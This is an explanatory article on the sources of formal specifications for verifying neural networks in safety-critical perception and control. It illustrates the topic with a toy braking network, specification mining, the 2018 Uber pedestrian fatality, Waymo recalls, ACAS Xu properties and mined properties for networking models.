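# Where the formal specifications for safety-critical machine perception can come from

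## What a formal specification is, and why perception networks rarely have one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. A proof covers every input in a stated range, not just the ones somebody has tested. Engineers have verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the small core programs of some operating systems) this way, and over the past decade researchers have extended the method to neural networks.

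A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Perception networks turn data from a sensor, most often a camera, into a description of the surroundings, such as whether a person is standing on the road or how far the car is from the middle of its lane. The car's or aircraft's control software then acts on that description, so an error in it can cause a fatal accident.

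Formally verifying a perception network means proving that it meets a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what a system must do, precise enough for a program to check. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), names the lack of formal specifications as one of the main reasons these networks are hard to verify, along with their size and their sensitivity to small changes in the surroundings. The specification gap is the lack of a checkable statement of what a learned component must do to be safe.

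### Preconditions, postconditions and a network of two neurons

Almost all the properties that researchers prove about neural networks have the same form. For a network N,

for all x, P(x) implies Q(N(x)).

Here P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition: for every input x that meets P, the output must meet Q. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove such a property or to find a counterexample, which is an input that meets P but whose output breaks Q. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives this form as the standard one and lists more than a dozen verifiers that work on it, including Marabou and αβ-CROWN. Both conditions are usually linear, meaning that they bound weighted sums of the input or output numbers.

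A very small network is enough to show the procedure. Suppose that x is the distance to an obstacle, in tens of metres, and that the output is a braking force between 0 (none) and 2 (full). The network has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(3 − x)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − x)

N(x) = h₁ − 2h₂

An engineer asks for at least half of full braking whenever the obstacle is within twenty metres. The precondition is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and the postcondition is N(x) ≥ 1. In this range 3 − x is always positive, so the first neuron is always on. The second is on only when x is below 1. Between 1 and 2, the second neuron contributes nothing, so N(x) = 3 − x. Between 0 and 1, both neurons are on, so N(x) = (3 − x) − 2(1 − x) = 1 + x. N(x) is at least 1 in both cases, so two lines of arithmetic prove the property for all the infinitely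 many distances in the range.

A second engineer might require a braking force of at least 1.5 within ten metres. The precondition is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the postcondition is N(x) ≥ 1.5. The network returns 1 at x = 0, so x = 0 is a counterexample, as is every other distance below five metres.

Verifiers for real networks do much the same thing on a larger scale. Two ReLU neurons have at most four combinations of on and off, but a thousand neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and much of the research is about avoiding checking them one at a time. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A verifier may also finish without either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Any proof it does find applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that such a proof may not hold for the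 rounded arithmetic of an actual computer.

The two braking properties also show that a network can provably satisfy a property and still have an obvious fault. Within ten metres, this network always brakes less hard as the obstacle gets closer, and at the point of contact it applies half the force that it applies at ten metres. The first property is nevertheless true of it, and a better verifier would not have changed the result. Engineers therefore separate verification, which is checking whether the system meets the property, from validation, which is checking whether the property is the right one. A proof provides only verification. *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002) states, "No checker can assess how well the specifications reflect programmer intent." The second engineer caught the fault because she knew something about braking that was not in the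 network.

### Why nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The braking network was easy to specify because its input is a distance, and people can say how the network should respond to a given distance. The oldest benchmark in the field, a network for aircraft collision avoidance, was similarly easy to specify. It takes five measurements as input, and the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it.

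Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a camera network answers "pedestrian" for every image with a pedestrian in it. The postcondition is easy to write, because it only requires one output number to be larger than the others. But the network's inputs are pixels, so the precondition has to be a formula over perhaps a million brightness values that is true for every picture of a pedestrian and false for every other picture. It has to cover people who are crouching, half hidden by a parked van, or out in the rain at dusk. Such a formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the engineer could install it in the car instead of the network. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of university lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), makes the same point about dogs and cats, arguing that if we could write down when a picture shows one or the other, we would probably not need a network.

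Researchers who work on actual driving networks report the same obstacle. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network from the carmaker Audi that computes the next point for a car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never suggests a sharp left when the road bends strongly to the right, but they call it "practically impossible" to express "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on the input. Mitra and colleagues call it unrealistic to specify lane markings by the colour density of pixels. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (2020), Serrano, Sylla and Warren of HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, say it is impossible to formally specify that a classifier recognises pedestrians correctly in a form that network verifiers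 can analyse.

These are the judgements of experienced people, not theorems, and "impossible" is too strong if taken literally. Every trained pedestrian detector is already a precise formula over pixels, but nobody has one that they know to be correct. An engineer can use a second detector as the definition of "pedestrian" and verify the first against it, but that leaves open whether the second detector is right. Cheng's team and Serrano's team both end up using a learned component in place of a definition.

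Leaving out the precondition does not help either. Cheng and colleagues found that when they allowed every pixel to take any value, the verifier always produced counterexamples, but experts rejected them because they were textureless images far from anything a camera would record. The specification therefore needs a second definition, that of the images the network can encounter in operation. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, no precise mathematical definition of that set exists in most cases. The usual substitute is a small region around each training image, which is one reason so much of the field deals with robustness, the requirement that small changes to an image leave the network's answer the same.

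The requirement can be written without mentioning pixels by referring to ground truth, which is what is actually in the scene, as opposed to what the network reports. If s is the true distance of the car from the centre of its lane and s′ is the network's estimate, then |s′ − s| ≤ r, for some tolerated error r, states exactly what a lane detector should do. Mitra and colleagues regard requirements of this kind as easy to state, but note that a network verifier cannot check them. The verifier has the network, its inputs and its outputs, but not s, and calculating s from the pixels would require a perfect lane detector. Engineers can get s from a simulator, or at greater expense from an instrumented car on a real road, and compare it with s′ image by image. This is useful as testing, but it covers only the images they tried.

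### Specifications are scarce in ordinary software too

Conventional programs, like neural networks, usually lack a formal specification. *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), an essay by Mike Dodds of Galois, which does formal verification for clients, argues that precise specifications exist only in a few unusual domains. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have them, and are also the success stories of verification, but web browsers and word processors don't. Dodds thinks that for most systems nobody could write a coherent specification. When he asks clients for one, they give him a two-slide deck or 7,000 pages of half-structured prose. When his team finds that the system departs from the document, the client may answer that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago.

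Most of this comes from the long experience of one practitioner, Dodds. His best evidence is the PDF file format, which has an official standard, a body that maintains it and many working programs. Galois spent several years formalising it. The resulting specification matched neither what existing PDF readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do, because a large share of real files are faulty and every reader repairs them in its own way. Dodds thinks AI may soon make proofs easy to produce. He expects that people will then quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, and be stuck after that. "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," he writes, referring to Anthropic's language model.

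Some properties are easy to specify because they apply to every program in a given language, such as never reading past the end of an array or never following an empty reference. Properties particular to one program or library are harder to specify. For these, *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) proposed using a tool to extract the rules from programs that already work. A mined property is one that a tool extracts automatically from data, a trained network or an existing program.

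Their tool records the calls that running programs make to a library and groups the calls that concern the same object. From these groups it learns a state machine, a diagram of which call may follow which, and it deletes the transitions that programs rarely use. For a network connection, the diagram would show a program creating the socket, binding it to an address, listening, accepting a connection, reading and writing, and then closing. A person inspects the diagram before anyone uses it to look for bugs. The method relies on an assumption that the project's web page, *Specification Mining*, summarizes as "Common behavior is correct behavior."

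The experiment in the same paper shows how far one can trust the maxim. Ammons and colleagues looked for a rule about copying and pasting in X11, the windowing system of Unix computers. The rule requires a program that claims ownership of the selected text to pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. When they trained the tool on all their recordings, it did not find the rule, because there were few recordings and several of them broke it. So they fed in the programs one by one. Whenever a recording did not fit the rule as learned so far, an expert decided whether the rule was too narrow or the program was at fault. Of 16 programs, five violated the rule, two of them through real bugs and three harmlessly. The final state machine closely matched a plain-English description in a published manual of X11 conventions. The tool did help to find bugs by singling out recordings that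 did not fit the partly learned rule, but an expert with a manual to go by had to judge each of those recordings and keep the faulty ones out of the training data.

The well-known tool Daikon mines a different kind of property. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes how it monitors the variables of a running program, tests 75 kinds of relation between them (x is never zero, x is at most y, the list is sorted) and reports those that held in every run and are unlikely to be coincidence. Applied to a simple stack, a data structure from which the last item added is the first to come out, Daikon reported that no item on the stack is ever empty. The stack has no such requirement, but the tests had never put an empty item on it. *Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) describes false specifications of this sort as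 a common problem with mining tools, since all of them generalise from a limited number of observations.

A verifier can remove some of the false properties in a mined specification. Nimmer and Ernst passed Daikon's output for eleven Java programs to an automatic checker, which confirmed 96 per cent of the reported properties. The output also contained 91 per cent of the properties that the checker needed to rule out certain kinds of crash. These are good figures, and they show that a machine can both find a property and confirm it. But the checker confirmed only that the programs always behave as they did in the test runs. The mined specification describes actual behaviour, as Nimmer and Ernst say, and that may differ from what the programmer intended. A person still has to decide whether the program does what it should. This takes a minute for a stack, but it is much harder when the mined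 property is a list of neurons inside an image network.

### Three questions to ask of any proved property

The property in a specification may come from an engineer, a traffic rule, the training data, or the trained network itself, or someone may have worked backwards to it from a requirement on the whole vehicle. The X11 rule came from two sources, the running programs and the manual, and it is credible because they agree.

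When a perception network is called "verified," the proof may cover all inputs or only small regions around a few hundred images. It may apply to the network in the car or only to a simplified model of it. Some properties called specifications have been tested but not proved.

Mining properties from a network's outputs can expose rare errors, because they differ from its usual behaviour, but not errors that the network makes consistently. If a network misses every pedestrian under an umbrella, its outputs include no correct detections of such pedestrians to compare the errors with, so a property mined from them will include the mistake. The braking network, for example, wrongly brakes harder as the distance to an obstacle increases within ten metres. Anyone who recorded its outputs could mine that pattern as a rule, and a verifier would prove that the network follows it.

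## A missing requirement in a fatal crash: Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system. The system was in control, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and does not assign blame.

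The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Much of what went wrong afterwards resulted from the software's design.

### From first detection to impact

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane.

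When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history and predicted its path as though it had just appeared. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary, so they counted as obstacles only if they were already in the car's way. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Without that goal, it could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

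The nearest crosswalk to Herzberg was 380 feet away. From the car's recorded data, the NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
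| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The NTSB's measurements indicate that Herzberg walked about 30 feet across the road, from where she was first detected to the middle of the car's lane, in 5.6 seconds, a little over five feet per second. If she kept a steady pace, a straight line through her first few positions would have led to the point of impact. The software had those positions but stopped using them each time it reclassified her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

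The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which started a one-second delay that Uber called "action suppression". During the delay, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but no alert told her so. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9 on that road. It calculated that it could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

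The software never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, attributes this to the missing crosswalk, since the design made no provision for people crossing elsewhere. The final report repeats that explanation, but its analysis lists the wrong class and the missing goal as separate limitations. Separating them makes more sense, because a rule about crosswalks explains why the software did not predict that a pedestrian would cross, but not why it classified a woman with a bicycle as a car.

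### The probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, not the design of the software. It attributed that failure to her personal phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. Her streaming account was playing a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

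The NTSB listed three contributing factors at Uber, which were inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated-vehicle testing. The software faults come under risk assessment, because the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the limitations it could expect in its system, including the failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

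Other safeguards might have saved Herzberg even with the software as it was. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

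### Two properties that the design would have failed

An engineer could have written down two requirements that this design does not meet. One is that a change of class must not erase an object's motion history. Let c(o, t) be the class of object o at time step t, p(o, t) its position, and H(o, t) its tracking history. Then

for all o and t, c(o, t+1) ≠ c(o, t) implies H(o, t+1) = H(o, t) followed by p(o, t+1).

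Every change of class in Uber's system is a counterexample to the property. The property refers only to records that the software already keeps, so it doesn't need to define a pedestrian in pixels. The difficult part is defining o, because someone has to decide when two detections belong to the same object. Uber's software treated Herzberg as a new object each time its classification of her changed. An engineer could link two detections if an object could have moved from one position to the other in the time between them, but this might sometimes confuse two people walking close together.

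The other requirement is that the software must allow for a pedestrian to cross anywhere:

for all o and t, c(o, t) = pedestrian implies that the predicted paths of o include one across the road.

Uber's design fails this too. When the software has only just detected someone standing at the kerb far from a crosswalk, it assigns them no goal of crossing and has not yet measured any movement that would suggest one. But the recording of the crash contains no violation of the property, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and so the precondition was never true. An engineer who checked only the recording would have passed the design. Extending the precondition to objects of every class on the road would cover her case, but it would also make the car brake for many things that are not about to move, and Uber had delayed the brakes because of false alarms.

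After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to include jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals. It also removed the braking delay. Uber then ran its own simulation, replaying the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. According to the NTSB, the new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much either the tracking requirement or the jaywalking requirement would have achieved alone.

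### Where the two properties could have come from

In a hazard analysis, engineers ask how each part of a system could fail or meet a situation it cannot handle, and write requirements to prevent the dangerous outcomes. Uber already knew enough to write the property about crossing. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median opposite the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. But nobody had written a requirement for the software to handle jaywalkers. At the time, Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

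The property about motion history is harder to find this way, because no situation on the road suggests it. An engineer would have to ask what the path prediction does when an object is misclassified or its class changes. That is a reasonable question about an experimental system whose developers expect mistakes, but it is much easier to think of after the crash.

Traffic law could have supplied only the property about crossing, and only to an engineer who read enough of it. Arizona forbids pedestrians to cross between neighbouring intersections with traffic signals except at a marked crosswalk, and those who cross outside a crosswalk must give way to vehicles. An engineer who read only those rules might arrive at something like Uber's design. But drivers in Arizona must also "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway." This covers jaywalkers, though an engineer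 would still have to turn "due care" into distances and speeds. These laws don't cover tracking history, because no human driver forgets where a pedestrian was a second ago on realizing that she is pushing a bicycle.

The remaining source is the system's own behaviour. If an engineer had run a specification-mining tool on Uber's recordings before the crash, it could have reported three rules: the software discards an object's earlier positions when predicting its path after a change of class, it never predicts that an object classed as "other" will move, and it never assigns the goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The recordings would contain no exceptions, however many trips they covered, because Uber had programmed the software to work this way. A verifier could then have proved all three rules. The mined specification would have recorded the faults as normal behaviour,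 and the software would have complied with it on the night of the crash.

Mining could still have helped in two ways. A person who read the rule about earlier positions might have seen that it was dangerous. The tool might also have found that most objects keep their class from one moment to the next, in which case the rapid switching between "vehicle" and "other" would have stood out as unusual. The loss of history at each switch would still have looked normal, because it happened every time.

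The choice of data also matters. Uber's staff regularly reviewed video from the cars' cameras. If they had marked where people actually walked, a tool could have mined those paths instead of the software's predictions, and it would have found people crossing away from crosswalks. Comparing the software's output with this ground truth can expose an error that the software makes every time, but people have to mark the paths first.

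### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

A driving system can fail because its perception software misses or misidentifies what is there, or because its planning software chooses the wrong action even though the perception output is good enough. In Tempe, the perception software assigned the wrong classes, and the rules for prediction and braking made the consequences worse. Much less public information is available about later incidents. Manufacturers file recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and several recent ones from the robotaxi company Waymo concern a type of object or scene that its cars mishandled.

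In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software, after some had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, which it lists as prompted by media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The requirement already existed, because Texas, where many of the incidents took place, requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped.

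Waymo reports in its NHTSA recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, that no collisions occurred and that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" as the cars passed the buses. This does not rule out a perception failure, since Uber's system reported no sensor fault in Tempe either. According to the news summary *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the cars had stopped or were about to stop before they drove on, which suggests that the software had registered some reason to stop. It may then have lost track of the flashing lights or the stop arm, or it may have registered them throughout and applied the wrong rule about when to go. The NTSB is investigating the incidents in Austin, including one on 12 January, a month after the recall.

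The recall over flooded roads looks more like a planning failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on faster roads "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the recall covered 3,791 cars and followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car met impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the water, but the car did not stop. To stop at the right times, however, it also has to judge the water's depth, which is a perception task. If it underestimated the depth, slowing down was a sensible response to a wrong estimate.

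A third recall, from the summer of 2026, concerns cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the recall notice attributes this to wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both. The requirement that a car must not enter a closed freeway is easy to state, but an engineer who wanted to prove that a car meets it could not tell from the notice whether to write a property for the network that interprets the images or for the planner. Only the first would need a definition of a construction zone.

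## Control networks with a reference to copy: aircraft collision avoidance and network traffic

A network that receives measurements is easiest to specify when it replaces a program that engineers already trust. One example is the field's oldest benchmark, a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close.

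The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for each situation from a mathematical model and stored the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, possibly too much for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks of less than 3 megabytes to replace it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a new verifier and used it to check ten properties of these prototype networks. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of the five people who wrote the paper, had also worked on compressing the table.

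### Ten hand-written properties

ACAS Xu uses seven pieces of information: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two select one of 45 networks, and the other five are that network's inputs. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and scores five advisories. These are "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft need not turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

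One of the properties concerns an intruder coming straight at the aircraft. Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its relative heading in radians, and v_own and v_int the two speeds in feet per second. Then

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Here the intruder is about a third of a mile away, within 3.5 degrees of dead ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so an advisory of "clear of conflict" would be plainly wrong.

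Katz and colleagues checked each property on between one and 45 of the networks:

| Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 broken |
| Intruder dead ahead and approaching | no "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
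| Intruder dead ahead, flying the same way but slower | no "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | proved |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| Large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | undecided |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | broken |
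| Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | strong left | 1 | proved |
| Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

The verifier ran out of time on the undecided cases. It also calculates with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding error small but acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

The 35 networks that broke the same property broke it when the intruder was more than ten miles away. The engineers had expected that "clear of conflict" would never rank last at that distance, but later decided that it was acceptable if it did. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to keep turning. That explains why one kind of turn would rank above "clear of conflict", but not why all four do, including turns in the opposite direction.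 Comparing the networks' scores with those in the lookup table would show whether this ranking came from the table or arose only in the networks.

The table did settle the case where the previous advisory was "weak left". The verifier found an input for which the network recommended neither of the two permitted advisories and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

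As with the braking network, every input is a physical quantity, so a precondition can be written in one line. Engineers could also look up the system's intended behavior in the table. The table probably influenced the property about head-on encounters, because that property excludes the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. Physics does not explain the 60-second limit, because the aircraft pass each other within a second and would be just as safe with 40 seconds left, when the property still forbids "clear of conflict".

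### What the ten properties leave uncovered

The plain-English descriptions of the properties are broader than the formulas. The property for an intruder "sufficiently far away" covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction. All four properties that Katz and colleagues proved for a single network have a similar restriction, of 0.6 degrees at most. Of the ten properties, only the ban on strong turns at large vertical separation covers a network's whole input range, and the verifier could not decide it.

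The head-on property covers about one forty-millionth of a network's input space, measured by multiplying the ranges of the five inputs. This measure is crude because a few dangerous situations matter more than many harmless ones, but even in those dangerous situations the property is a weak requirement. Aircraft 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second meet in 0.93 seconds, during which a strong turn would move an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. The proof rules out an absurd answer at the last moment, but does not show that the system warns early enough to help.

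Each property also concerns a single advisory, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in a closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the networks' next inputs. They worked backwards from dangerous states and found the system unsafe. In one encounter they trace, the networks advise a weak right turn as the distance falls from about 4,200 feet to 2,500, and change to a strong turn only at 2,300.

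Other researchers have since used a tool called Prophecy to extract more properties from the networks' inner layers, but the ten from 2017 are still a good example of what experts can write when conditions are favourable. Checking them revealed one real error and one surprise that the experts chose to accept, but missed the danger the system exists to prevent.

### Mining properties from older algorithms

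If the properties come from an older program, a tool could extract them from that program directly. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues built such a tool, SpecTRA, for neural networks that manage internet traffic (*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, 2024). They call the traditional algorithms that these networks replace "references".

The main example is video streaming. The software downloads a video in four-second chunks, and before each chunk it chooses one of six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. A higher bitrate gives a better picture, but if the connection is too slow for it, the buffer of downloaded video runs empty and playback stops. Pensieve, a well-known neural network, makes this choice. The two references are an algorithm that chooses based on how full the buffer is and one that uses model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of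 the connection.

It is hard for a person to say that a particular bitrate is wrong, and experts have mostly written properties for extreme cases. SpecTRA needs only recordings of what the references did:

1. It divides the range of each input into equal parts, 100 in the case of video, which cuts the input space into small boxes. For video, the inputs are the amount of video in the buffer and the last three download times.
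2. It keeps the boxes that contain enough recordings of every reference.
3. For each of these boxes, it lists all the outputs that any reference chose. It drops the box if the list includes every possible output, because the references then rule nothing out.
4. It groups neighbouring boxes with similar lists, using a standard clustering method.
5. It draws the smallest rectangular region around each group. The region becomes the precondition, and the outputs that the references chose inside it become the postcondition.

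The region around a group can also contain situations in which nobody recorded the references. SpecTRA therefore searches for regions with a small total volume that cover as many of the useful boxes as possible. The total volume is the sum over all properties S of the product over all inputs i of (r_i − l_i), where S allows input i to lie between l_i and r_i. The tool does not find the exact minimum, but it finishes in under 30 seconds.

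It produced 30 properties for Pensieve. One applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video, the last two downloads took between 2.8 and 6.6 seconds each, and the one before them took between 5.4 and 9.2 seconds. The network must then choose a bitrate of 300 or 750 kilobits per second. This requirement makes sense because only about one chunk is left in the buffer, and the next may take longer to download than that chunk takes to play.

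Chaudhary and colleagues judge the properties by support and confidence. Support is the share of recorded situations that meet at least one precondition, and confidence is the share of those in which the chosen bitrate satisfies every property that applies. On new recordings, the properties for the buffer-based algorithm had a support of 96 per cent and a confidence of 100 per cent. For the planning algorithm, the figures were 59 and 87 per cent. Hand-written properties from earlier research had a support of only 1 and 7 per cent, and those from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, applied to none of the recordings. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes five bitrate networks whose properties still concern monotonicity (an output never falls, or never rises, as an input increases) and bounds on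 the prediction error.

The team then ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on three sizes of Pensieve, with a limit of ten minutes per property:

| Network | Confidence on new recordings | Proved | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99% | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 97% | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Large | 98% | 1 | 28 | 1 |

Some of the violations are clearly bad decisions. In one attack on the large network, about one chunk was left in the buffer and the previous download had been slow, yet the network chose the highest bitrate. The buffer-based algorithm would have chosen the lowest. In another, the buffer was well filled and only the last download had been slow, but the network chose the lowest bitrate. The buffer-based algorithm would have allowed 1,850.

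Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the networks may not be trustworthy enough for practical use. Their evidence is that 28 of the 30 properties were broken, but this is weaker than it seems because one counterexample breaks a property, however rare it is. In the recordings, the networks complied in at least 97 per cent of the situations covered. The planning algorithm, one of the two sources of the properties, complied in only 87 per cent, and it would fail too if a verifier could check it in the same way. Chaudhary and colleagues themselves describe the mined properties as "guidance rather than strict requirements".

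A program could also satisfy all 30 properties by choosing a bitrate of 750 kilobits per second every time, whatever the connection. None of the properties applies when the buffer holds more than 15 seconds of video, although it can hold 60.

For congestion control, which decides how fast a computer sends data, SpecTRA mined a single property from two standard algorithms, BBR and Cubic. The property requires the sending rate to rise or fall under certain conditions. Aurora, the network it applies to, can change its rate by any amount, so the property rules out only a change of exactly zero. Chaudhary and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had observed Aurora repeatedly lowering its rate until it reached the minimum, on an excellent connection. A network with this fault would satisfy the property at every step on the way down. Even a proof of the property would therefore have given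 little assurance, and the verifier timed out on all three versions of Aurora.

### Mining properties from recorded answers

Many neural networks do not replace an older algorithm. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) mines properties from data that already contain the right answers. In one test, a neural network predicts the upload speed at a mobile base station from the four previous measurements. The right answer is the next measured speed, which does not depend on the neural network.

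AutoSpec trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data at a threshold in one of the inputs, each time choosing the split that best separates cases with different answers. Each path through the tree ends in a box, which becomes a precondition. The postcondition is the most common answer in the box if the answers are categories, or the range within one standard deviation of their average if they are numbers. The tool discards any property whose range is wider than a fifth of all possible values, since nearly every network would satisfy it.

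For the evaluation, Jin and colleagues use data that played no part in building the tree. Precision is the share of covered cases in which the recorded answer satisfies the properties. Recall measures how few cases the properties leave uncovered, and the F1 score combines the two. On the upload speeds, they compared the decision tree with two simpler methods and with rules that people had written:

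| Source of the properties | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Grid of equal boxes | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| Clusters of similar inputs | 69.6% | 99.9% | 82.1% |
| Decision tree (AutoSpec) | 71.9% | 100.0% | 83.6% |

The hand-written rules are based on the assumption that a steady rise or fall in speed will continue and that a stable speed will stay stable. They cover only a minority of cases, but are right more often than any of the mined sets. AutoSpec covers nearly all cases, but in 28 per cent of those it covers, the speed the base station measured breaks a property, so a network that predicted every speed perfectly would break the properties just as often. This is probably due in large part to the choice of one standard deviation, because that range leaves out almost a third of the values in a normal distribution.

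The decision tree did much better at recognising attacks in network traffic, a task with 78 inputs, where its precision was 99.96 per cent. On a radio task with 4,096 inputs, its precision dropped to 43 per cent. Jin and colleagues call inputs of this size an open challenge.

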